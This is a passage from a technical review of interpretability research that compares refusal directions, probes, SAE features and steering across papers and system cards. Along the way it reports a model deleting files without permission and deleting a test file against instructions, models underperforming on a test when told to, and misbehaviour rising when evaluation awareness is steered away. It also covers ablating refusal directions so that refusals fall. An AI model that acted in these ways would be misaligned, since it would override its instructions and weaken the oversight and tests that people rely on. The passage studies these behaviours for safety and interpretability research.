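and the same equation holds with λ and μ exchanged. Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation at layer l. The ablation takes place at every layer, so any indirect effects have a chance to build up. In words, removing one direction leaves the expression of the other unchanged. The researchers imposed this condition approximately, by penalising differences at the last token of harmful prompts. They found several directions that nearly met it and affected refusal clearly more than random vectors did, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one. Combining differences in means from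 several layers brought no such gain.

These results are good evidence that more than one direction contributes to refusal. They are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because two representationally independent directions can still feed the same later computation. For example, two directions with no other connection would still count as representationally independent if the final layer responded to the sum of the coordinates along them.

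The directions also have a common origin. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target answers for gradient descent by intervening on the model with the difference-in-means direction, so the new directions were optimized to reproduce effects of the old one. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have prevented the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

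Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. A request may be incomplete, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, four of which were unrelated to safety. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations for 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones.

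They describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions as typical, but only 18 of the 55 cosines in their table for Gemma-2-9B are in that range. The 55 values run from −0.06 to 0.92, with a median of 0.57. Noise does not explain the low values, since directions from different samples of the same kind had average cosines of at least 0.97. That figure is somewhat inflated for the smallest sets, because two samples of 32 from a pool of 47 prompts must have at least 17 in common.

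The directions clearly differ, but a cosine of 0.5 is poor evidence that they also share a refusal feature. Ten of the 11 used the same pool of benign prompts. Let a and c be the average activations for two kinds of refusal and b the average for the benign pool, all measured from a common origin. Suppose that the three vectors have length one and are perpendicular, so that the two kinds have nothing in common. The directions are a − b and c − b, and

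cos(a − b, c − b) = b·b / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The shared benign prompts alone would then put the cosine in the middle of the "typical" range.

Differences between datasets may have raised the cosines further. For nine of the directions, the prompts that called for refusal came from one dataset and the benign prompts from another. For the remaining two, both safety directions, both sets of prompts came from the same dataset. The cosines of these two with the four non-safety kinds were between −0.06 and 0.31. Four other safety directions, which mixed datasets, had cosines of 0.33 to 0.67 with the same non-safety kinds.

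Steering with any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. In the main comparison, each direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both the harmful and the benign prompts. But steering this strong makes the model refuse almost everything, so it can't reveal much difference between directions. At 60% of that strength, the four non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 47–71% of benign prompts, and the other seven 96–100%. Directions that caused similar refusal rates on benign prompts also caused similar rates on harmful ones, so they shared a trade-off between the two. One exception was in Qwen-7B, where steering with the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed the refusal rate.

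The directions differed more in how they made the models refuse. When steered with the direction for unsupported requests, Gemma always cited its own limitations, while most safety directions led it to mention harm or ethics. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar effect in the same model. Adding a direction for harmful requests to prompts of another category steadily changed the vocabulary of the refusals, but the refusal rate stayed above 80%. A random direction of the same size had little effect on the vocabulary.

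Ablation also distinguished safety refusals from other refusals. Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction and tested the models on prompts that Gemma normally refuses. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety category, but still refused 34–45% of those in the four non-safety categories. The paper reports that roughly 30–50% of non-safety refusals remained across three models, although for incomplete requests the figure fell to 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. The figures for those two models are harder to interpret because the prompts were chosen from Gemma's refusals, not their own. The Gemma result suggests that non-safety refusals rely partly on something other than this direction. But more than half of them disappeared, so they probably have something in common with safety refusals too.

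Other ablation results in the paper depend so heavily on the choice of prompts that a weak effect does not show that a kind of refusal has its own feature. When tested on a common set of harmful prompts, ten of the 11 single-kind directions reversed no more than 4% of Gemma's refusals. By contrast, the main text reports that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 69.5–87.1% of refusals across the three models. But the appendix shows that those figures are the best results from several other ways of choosing prompts, and that the mixture itself averaged only 35–46%. Even two directions computed from the same dataset gave very different results in Gemma, 1.8% and 75.8%.

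Joad and colleagues attribute the similar steering effects to a core of shared SAE features. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked an SAE's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, whereas random lists would have had none in common.

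The method of counting may have inflated this core. The shared benign prompts make the rankings more alike. The activations also came from a single token just before the reply, where relatively few features may be active. If fewer than 1,000 features were more active on refused prompts, ties at zero would have filled the rest of each list, and sorting software usually puts ties in the same order. A smaller steering test is more convincing. Steering with the average direction of only ten top-ranked features also increased refusals, and random features had much weaker effects. This supports a link between those features and refusal, but not the size of the shared core.

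Better-matched prompts give clearer evidence that different kinds of refusal overlap. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with each set on a single topic. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as details about a fictional person, and another asks for something it should decline on safety grounds. The other two are slightly edited versions of these that the model should answer. Each kind of refusal therefore has its own controls, which avoids the problem of sharing one pool of benign prompts. In six models, the two refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

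The paper also reports that each direction has a component of 0.92–0.95 along a "common direction", the line halfway between the two. This follows from the cosine between the two directions. If two unit vectors have a cosine of c, each has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with that line, which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79.

Probes transferred better in one direction than the other, a difference the cosines did not show. Probes trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Perhaps the probes trained on knowledge refusals learned an easier cue in those prompts, such as invented names, instead of refusal.

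### One feature or one route to the output?

Cheng and colleagues followed the effects of refusal vectors through the rest of the model. They obtained vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways:

- difference in means, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions;
- next-token prediction, which adjusts a vector until the steered model is likely to produce sample responses with the desired behaviour;
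- preference optimisation, which adjusts a vector until the model favours one of two responses that differ only in that behaviour.

The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. To find each vector's circuit, the researchers ran the model with and without steering and used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the change in output. They did this at every token of the response where the two runs favoured different words, and kept just enough of the most important connections for the circuit to carry at least 85% of the effect. For the difference-in-means vector, this took about 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma and 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama. The connections left out carried almost none of the effect.

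The circuits of different vectors shared about 90% of the smaller circuit's connections. This measure gives higher values than Jaccard overlap, but that does not explain the agreement. The largest circuits contained about 14% of all connections, so a random small circuit would have shared only about 14% of its connections with them.

The more important test was to steer with one vector while only another vector's circuit could respond. Every combination preserved most of the steering effect. Random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10%, so circuit size alone does not explain the result.

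One explanation is that all three vectors contain the same refusal feature and the rest of each vector has little effect. The low cosines are compatible with this, because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with a feature, and nothing else in common, have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other.

Another explanation is that the vectors act on different features that feed into the same later components. One vector might make the model treat a request as harmful, while another makes it more inclined to apologise. Any vector that turns an answer into a refusal has to make words such as "sorry" or "cannot" more likely, so the last part of the route to the output may be the same even when the starting features differ. The importance scores give more weight to this part because they measure each connection's effect on the choice of the next word.

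The experiment's design also made overlap more likely. All three vectors were applied at the layer that worked best for the difference in means (layer 15 of 26 in Gemma), and only connections from there onwards could belong to a circuit. Vectors applied at the same late layer have fewer possible routes to the output than vectors applied at different layers. Cheng and colleagues list using a single layer and studying only refusal as limitations.

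The lack of a second behaviour for comparison matters more. Random connections are an easy comparison because most of them have little influence on the output. A circuit for steering the model into French at the same layer would be a much harder comparison. Some connections probably carry a lot of information whatever the subject, so the French circuit might also preserve most of the refusal effect. If it did, the successful exchanges would provide little evidence about refusal.

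The study includes some evidence about what the shared route carries. Freezing the attention patterns, which determine which tokens each head reads from, weakened steering by only 9% on average. Freezing the values that the heads pass on weakened it by 64%. The researchers also worked out which words each head's response to a vector would make more likely. For one head, these included words like "forbidden" for all three vectors, which fits a shared feature. For another, they included words about harm for the vectors from difference in means and preference optimisation, but not for the one from next-token prediction, so the vectors do not affect every head in the same way.

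Cheng and colleagues also found that the most important coordinates of the three vectors overlapped far more than expected by chance. This overlap adds less evidence than it seems to, because they selected coordinates by how sensitive the output was to each one. That sensitivity depends largely on the model, so similar coordinates would tend to rank highest for any vector that affects the same words.

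Two experiments would help decide between the explanations. The first would remove the component that the vectors share and test whether the remainders still cause refusals. If they do, a single shared feature cannot fully explain the vectors' effects. The second would test whether the circuits, which were found in steered models, also produce refusals without steering.

### Harmfulness and refusal

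In the usual contrast set, the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so a direction computed from that set may represent harmfulness, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two by looking at requests the model had handled wrongly, such as harmless ones it refused. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template text, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

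The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell them apart, they ended each prompt by asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "No" or "Certainly". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

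The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request. The second is weaker evidence, because the answer would also have stayed at "No" if the vector had no effect or simply favoured negative words. When a reader raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may just produce words associated with refusal and not represent a decision to decline.

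An appendix by Joad and colleagues supports the separation more directly. They compared benign requests that Gemma refused with benign requests that it answered, so refusal varied while harmfulness stayed roughly fixed. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the standard one, even though both used answered benign requests as their baseline, which would normally raise the cosine. The new direction was less stable (its self-agreement was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the standard one), but noise of that size would still allow a cosine of 0.84. Much of the standard "refusal direction" therefore seems to reflect the difference between harmful and benign requests.

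Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied what information refusal depends on. In OLMo-3, copying a single harm direction between matched requests changed refusal about as much as copying a wider range of moral content. Copying the wider range did change the model's moral judgements. This suggests that harmfulness influences refusal but is distinct from it, though the test involved 42 pairs of requests in one model. In Llama, refusal seemed to depend on broader moral content.

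The same study helps interpret low and moderate cosines. At the template token where the decision to refuse appears, activations in four models had only 8 to 15 effective dimensions. For three of the models, the 95th percentile of chance cosines at this token was 0.41 to 0.51, so a cosine of 0.4 there may be due to chance.

Reblitz-Richardson found cosines of 0.08 to 0.32 between refusal and moral judgement in these three models and interprets them as active separation, but chance would also produce values that low. Ablation is better evidence that the two are distinct. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 reduced the refusal rate in the test from 0.25 to zero and left the moral judgement score almost unchanged (0.73 and 0.75). *HARC* (2026) later built on the distinction with a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

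### Probes that depend on where training starts

Differences between methods can also come from the data. In 2025, an experimenter found that a refusal probe and a difference in means could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.3. Probes trained from different random starting points also had clearly different directions. At first this looked like evidence that refusal has several dimensions. When someone asked why the probes had not converged, the experimenter blamed the dataset, which had only about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity.

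The mathematics of probes supports that diagnosis. The gradient of a logistic probe is a combination of the training activations, so 120 examples can change its weights in at most 120 dimensions. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,976 dimensions of the random starting weights never change, unless the training includes a penalty that shrinks them. Suppose two probes learn the same component, but each keeps a random leftover 1.5 times as long. By the formula for self-agreement, the cosine between them is only about 1/(1 + 1.5²), or 0.31. Starting from zero, or penalising large weights, removes most of this disagreement. A dataset that covers only one topic would still bias the probes, which might then all agree on a direction for refusing questions about cybersecurity.

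### Which claims about refusal hold up

For refusal, decodability and control are the best-supported of the claims someone might make in calling a feature real. Simple directions distinguish requests a model will refuse from those it will answer, and researchers have changed refusals in many models by adding or removing directions. They found these directions in quite different ways, so control does not depend on one method.

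There is also fairly good evidence that models use the direction found by Arditi and colleagues. Activation along it was high for ordinary harmful requests and low for harmless ones, and removing the direction reduced refusals without much damage to other abilities. Models therefore likely rely on at least part of the direction when nobody intervenes, but these results do not show which part.

The evidence suggests that refusal has no unique direction, since directions with low cosine similarity, and even perpendicular ones, can control it. We don't yet know whether any of them is a natural unit. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a single rotation maps the refusal representation from a transformer into Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, where it still controls refusal. This would be impressive if the rotation came from prompts unrelated to refusal,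 but less surprising if refusal examples helped determine it, because for any two directions there is a rotation that turns one into the other.

The label "refusal direction" is the most doubtful part. It fairly describes what happens when someone adds the vector, but the usual contrast set cannot separate declining a request from recognising harm, so agreement between methods that all use this set does not help to decide whether the direction should be named for refusal or for harmfulness. The most informative comparisons varied refusal and harmfulness separately and gave a different direction for each.

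## Agreement between probes and interventions

A probe tests whether information can be read from a model's activations, while an intervention tests whether changing those activations changes the model's behaviour. If the positive film reviews in a contrast set are longer than the negative ones, two probes trained on them might agree because both detect length rather than sentiment. But adding the length direction to the activations should change the model's verdict on a review only if that verdict depends on length. Agreement between a probe and an intervention is therefore better evidence than agreement between two probes, because fewer mistakes could produce it.

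How much an intervention adds to the evidence from a probe depends on how the intervention's direction was chosen. Steering with the probe's own direction tests that direction but doesn't find it independently. The evidence is stronger if a method that works by intervening, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), searches for a direction itself and finds one close to the probe's. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the best direction for reading a feature is often not the best one for steering it.

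### One feature, two directions

Let f be a review's sentiment and n its length, both measured from their averages, and suppose they vary independently. A layer stores them in two coordinates:

h = (f + 3n, n)

To read sentiment f from the activation h = (f + 3n, n), a probe has to cancel the length n in the first coordinate. The weights w = (1, −3) do this exactly, since w·h = f + 3n − 3n = f. To make a review more positive without changing its length, a researcher has to add a positive multiple of v = (1, 0). Both w and v are correct for the same sentiment feature, but the cosine between them is 0.32. The probe's correction for length is the same adjustment for scatter that makes a linear probe differ from a difference in means.

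The effect of steering along the probe's direction, (1, −3), depends on what later layers read. Adding (0.1, −0.3) raises the probe's output by 1. If later layers also read sentiment along (1, −3), this has the same effect as adding v. If they read only the first coordinate, it has a tenth of the effect of adding v.

Ablation can fail in the same way. Removing the component along w leaves (0.9f + 3n, n + 0.3f). The probe's output is then zero for every review, but the first coordinate still contains 90% of the sentiment signal. A low cosine or a failed ablation therefore doesn't prove the probe found the wrong feature. The dot product w·v, which is 1 here, is a better check.

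### Does removing the direction remove the behaviour?

In 2026, an experimenter used directions for refusal and sycophancy in several open models to detect each behaviour, steer it, and remove it by directional ablation, and compared the results. The directions came from difference in means and logistic regression. The experimenter reported that every direction separated new examples well, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and that steering with each one changed the behaviour steadily. Ablation gave much more varied results.

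| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference in means | Ablating the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 percentage points | Behaviour fell |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Behaviour fell | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Behaviour did not fall | No success at three of four checkpoints |

The difference in means for Mistral seems to have failed as a detector too, since the experimenter's own table gives it an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. The Gemma-2 and sycophancy results are more informative because both methods had passed the tests of detection and steering, yet each succeeded once where the other failed.

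The experimenter blames properties that happen to differ between the two groups, such as length or formality. In the example above, suppose positive reviews exceed negative ones by 1 in both sentiment and length. The difference in means is then (4, 1), most of which comes from length. If later layers read along (1, −3), ablating (4, 1) leaves 76% of the sentiment signal. To correct for this, the experimenter removed the direction of greatest variation within the groups and recomputed the difference in means, which in the example gives a multiple of (1, −3). In Gemma-2, this correction changed the 3-point rise in refusals to a 17-point fall.

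The corrected and uncorrected directions had a cosine of 0.54 in that case, compared with at least 0.92 for refusal in Llama-3. The experimenter suggests using this cosine to decide which direction to ablate. Of the 22 cases, 17 had a working direction, and the rule chose one in all 17. But its threshold came from the same 22 cases, so it still needs a test on new ones.

Ablation is a useful addition to steering, but the experimenter goes too far in treating it as the only proof that a model uses a direction. The test can give a false positive if a direction the model never uses activates a dormant pathway. It can also give a false negative if later layers rebuild the signal, as the experimenter acknowledges.

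### Features that a probe reads and features that matter

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe's direction down into SAE features and tested which of them affect behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to respond deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe, a truth direction from earlier research, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

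Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. The probe ranking uses |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the feature's. The gradient ranking uses how much the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False" changes when the feature's coefficient increases slightly. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. This is about 20 times the 0.6 expected by chance, though it is small in absolute terms and they call it weak.

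Some disagreement was to be expected, because the best direction for reading truth need not be the one to which the answer is most sensitive. By the chain rule, the gradient for a feature is dᵢ·∇M, where ∇M is the derivative of M with respect to the activation, so comparing the two rankings amounts to comparing w with ∇M. The rankings also ignore zᵢ, the feature's activity. Ablating a feature changes M by about −zᵢ(dᵢ·∇M), which is zero if the feature is inactive.

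Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading, including activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
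| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so a weaker disturbance does not explain why fewer answers changed. This result supports the claim in the paper's title.

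Probes do better in the top row of the table, where the selection took activity into account. Ablating the features that contributed most to the probe's reading changed almost as many answers as ablating the whole probe direction (18.1%), and three times as many as ablating the features with the largest gradients. Only 3 of the 16 top contributors were among the 16 features most aligned with the probe. Tiwari and colleagues therefore limit their negative conclusion to rankings that ignore activity. They are less clear about why the features high in both rankings succeeded. They suggest that these features are both active and aligned, but neither ranking measures activity.

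Two details weaken the comparison with behaviour. Random features are an easy control, because most SAE features are inactive on any given token and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Random active features would be a harder control. The model also did not lie consistently, which would have given an accuracy of 0%. In a sample of 800 statements, it answered "True" to 710 and was right 40% of the time. Ablating the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and made the model slightly less accurate. The features may therefore have more to do with the model's tendency to answer "True" than with whether a statement is true.

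The features a probe appears to use can also depend on its settings. Tiwari and colleagues excluded a logistic probe because a stronger penalty on its weights reduced the overlap between its top 30 features and those of the unpenalised version to a Jaccard index of 0.07. Its training accuracy still stayed at 98% or higher throughout.

### When the behaviour does not need the concept

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the difference between a test and real use. The best all-round probe, a difference in means, distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.816. Random directions scored 0.517, and classifiers based on prompt length or special characters scored below 0.6.

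They then instructed the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and tried to undo the drop by steering. They measured success by the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5%. The best SAE feature recovered 25%, and one SAE feature for Japanese emoticons, chosen as an unrelated control, recovered 21.8%. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model it was in real use recovered 83%.

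Guessing can explain the emoticon result. Each question has four options, so random answers would be right 25% of the time, and a model that scores 15.6% must be avoiding correct answers. Steering that only disrupted this avoidance would bring accuracy back to 25%, a recovery of 21.9%. The emoticon feature had almost exactly this effect, and the best SAE feature reached only about 26% accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues were unsure whether SAE steering had changed the model's beliefs or just added noise. Noise is the more likely explanation, because both accuracies are close to chance.

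The probe's failure to steer is weak evidence against the probe. The researchers had told the model to do badly, so it did not need to detect whether it was being tested, and they suggest that it did not use this representation for the task. The steering may also have been too weak. They scaled each probe direction to unit length and multiplied it by at most 1 before adding it, whereas activations in models of this kind are often dozens of units long. They could have separated these explanations by asking the model directly whether it was being tested and checking whether steering changed its answer.

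### Separate when read, mixed when steered

A direction that gives good probe and steering results for one concept may also affect other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then looked for SAE features for each label in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. When they only observed activations, the features looked well separated. Most predicted a single concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features.

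They then steered with the feature most correlated with each concept, setting it to five times its maximum activation, and measured the effects with probes on the final layer. Selectivity was the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on unrelated ones. The best single feature scored 1.29, but the averages for different SAEs ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. A score below 1 means the side effects together exceeded the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine concepts, such as "past tense" and "science", so the average side effect was roughly 15–50% as large as the intended effect. That is still substantial for features that had looked separate.

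The effect of steering with two features together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² was at least 0.98). Mueller and colleagues take this to mean that the features act on separate subspaces. A simpler explanation is that later layers respond roughly linearly. If a later layer reads tense along a direction r, adding the feature directions d₁ and d₂ changes its reading by r·d₁ + r·d₂, whatever the two directions represent. A feature is selective only if its dot product with r is close to zero.

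Like many steering experiments, the study used probes to measure the effects of steering, so the intervention did not provide evidence fully independent of probing. A probe on the final layer might detect a change in tense that never appears in the text.

Part of the mismatch may arise because a model uses different features to recognise a concept and to express it. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues, who found almost no overlap between the SAE features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. For example, a feature for negative reviews might be active while the model reads "dreadful" but do little to make it write "dreadful". Two methods that choose features by different criteria could then both be right even if they choose almost entirely different features.

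### When reading predicts steering

Some studies found closer agreement between probes and interventions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that SAE features closer to a probe's direction tend to be better for steering. It ranks features by how much their activity differs between positive and negative examples, and the cosine between a feature and the probe's direction falls roughly exponentially down the ranking. Some low-ranked features are also close to the probe, perhaps because the SAE has split one concept into several features.

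This evidence is indirect because it compares the cosines with statistical ranks, not with each feature's measured effect on the output. The ranks and the probe also come from the same activations. If Δzᵢ is the difference in a feature's average activity between the two groups and dᵢ is the feature's direction, the difference in mean activations is approximately the sum of Δzᵢdᵢ. Features with a large Δzᵢ will tend to point in a similar direction to this sum, and so to a probe, even if they have no effect on the output.

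The paper's steering experiments more directly support using similarity to choose features. When the researchers added features similar to the top-ranked ones, the share of non-toxic text from Gemma-2-2B was 2 to 6 percentage points higher than when they added random features from the same pool. However, these features were similar to each other, not necessarily to the probe.

The same experiments compared steering along a probe's direction with steering along a difference in means. The figures below are success rates in per cent. In the knowledge task, success means answering from a supplied text instead of from memory.

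| Task and model | No steering | Difference in means | Probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Llama-2-7B | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| Knowledge, Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-2B | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| Non-toxic text, Llama-2-7B | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 |
| Non-toxic text, Gemma-2-2B | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 |

The probe's direction did slightly better than the difference in means in four cases, but it had hardly any effect in the other two, where the difference in means worked well. A direction that can be used to detect a concept well can therefore also steer well, but researchers have to check each case.

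In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had earlier made a strong case that SAE features combine both roles. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They named features after the texts that activated them most, and found that strengthening a feature often had the effect its name suggested. When they set a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its maximum activation, the model called a user brilliant for inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, it pointed out that the saying was old.

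In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues also computed a difference in means, subtracting the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. They used the same handful of examples that had led them to the SAE feature. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. They noted that this applied only to directions computed from very few examples. The restriction matters because such directions are noisy, while the SAE had learned its features from far more text. According to Mueller and colleagues, later benchmarks generally found SAEs worse than simple methods that use labels.

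In Claude 3 Sonnet, the most active features were often not the most influential. In an example they called somewhat cherry-picked, Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer "Sacramento". A gradient-based estimate of each feature's contribution identified eight of those ten.

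### Random directions of matched size

Steering with SAE features also needs a control that disturbs the model as much as the steering does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested three SAE features related to philosophy, wonder and disclaimers about being an AI. Suppressing all three together in Qwen3-1.7B made the model fill some recipes and instructions with meaningless placeholders, such as "Vc. 100+". They compared this with 50 random directions, scaled to change the activation's length and angle by about the same amount.

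Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 texts (9.7%) when the three features were suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) with random directions. Five other sets of three SAE features, matched for the size of the push and the angles between features, produced none in 360 texts. The size of the push therefore cannot explain the placeholders.

The controls also did damage. Random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, and the unrelated features caused more repetition and other obvious breakdowns than the three under study. The test for placeholders also favours those three features, because it detects a specific kind of text that they had produced. The experiment is good evidence that the features cause a distinctive kind of damage, but not that they cause more damage overall than the controls.

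Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that a label based on the text that activates a feature can fail when the steering strength changes. In Qwen, the disclaimer feature was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Adding the feature reduced this to 34.4%, as the model switched to a contemplative style, and doubling the strength reduced it to zero. Many of the contemplative answers were repetitive, so part of the drop may have occurred because steering damaged the model's output. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as its label would suggest, but also made every answer use a collective "we". Most of these answers were fluent. A test at only one strength could have missed either effect.

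### Combined evidence in system cards

AI companies have begun to combine these methods in system cards, the reports they publish on how a model was tested. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview uses SAE features, vectors from contrast sets, and steering. It also uses an activation verbaliser, which is a language model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser's descriptions may include made-up details, but treats repeated mentions of a concept as solid evidence that the activations represent it.

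The card's best example of agreement concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut off real transcripts just before the action and had the model continue them. Vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" were more active before destructive actions than before a pause to think, and adding these vectors made destructive actions more likely. Vectors for negative emotions and careful personalities showed the opposite pattern on both tests. The researchers had not expected positive emotions to have this effect, so they are unlikely to have chosen the vectors to produce it. But they tested a large panel of vectors and features and reported the groups with reliable effects.

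SAE features for rule-breaking were often active during forbidden actions, but strengthening them encouraged the actions in some contexts and discouraged them in others. Anthropic suggests that strengthening them sometimes makes the violation more salient, which leads to caution. A feature can therefore be a good sign that a model is breaking a rule even if strengthening it makes the model more careful.

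The card also describes steering against evaluation awareness. Subtracting three vectors related to being tested or watched made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Control vectors from ordinary sentence pairs, such as a train arriving or leaving, had smaller or non-significant effects. The drop in mentions of testing indicates that the steering affected the intended concept, a check that would have helped with the failed steering in Llama. Most of the increase in misbehaviour was in cooperation with misuse, and deception changed little.

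In other cases, the methods disagreed. When the model deleted a test file against its instructions, the verbaliser described unwritten thoughts about a grader on about 10% of the tokens. The researchers found SAE features for rule-breaking but none for graders. They trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the SAE was too small to have learned one. This is plausible, but the prompt had mentioned rewards, so the verbaliser could also have inferred a grader from the context. If researchers treat agreement as evidence for a claim but attribute disagreement to one method's limitations, the comparison can't provide evidence against the claim.

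Anthropic says it did not test whether the model's apparent awareness of a grader affected its behaviour, and that all these analyses used early versions of the model. In a later card, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". "Aware" could mean that a feature for rule-breaking was active in the model, or that its representation of the rule influenced its actions. Reading activations can support the first claim, but the second also requires an intervention.

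## Agreement on weights and circuits

Researchers also try to find the weights, attention heads or connections that produce a behaviour. They usually compare the resulting sets by their overlap, which depends heavily on how large the sets are and how many are compared at once.

### Safety-related weights

Several research groups have proposed ways to locate the weights that make a chat model refuse harmful requests. If a model has such a "safety region", a method should find roughly the same region from different sets of harmful requests. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods this way. They ran each method on ten datasets of equal size to get ten regions. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of weights common to all ten regions by the number in at least one, which extends Jaccard overlap to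 ten sets.

The methods work with different units. One ranks individual weights by their SNIP or Wanda scores, and SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of weight matrices. NLSR uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed, trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product BA to a weight matrix. SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without weights used for ordinary tasks |
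|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP score | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda score | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 | LoRA entries | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | LoRA entries | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| SafeLayer | Layers | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

Ten-way overlap is a much stricter measure than pairwise overlap. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 are shared by all ten regions and 20 appear in no other region. Two regions then share 80 of 120 weights, an overlap of 0.67, but all ten share only 80 of 280, or 0.29. The lowest SNIP figures could therefore come from regions that share four-fifths of their weights. Ten random sets of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods seem to find patterns specific to each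 dataset, but most of these figures don't support a conclusion that strong.

The Mistral result is different, because an overlap of 0.01 means that the shared core can be at most 9% of each region. Even so, the ten LoRA updates may have been more alike than this suggests. For any invertible matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

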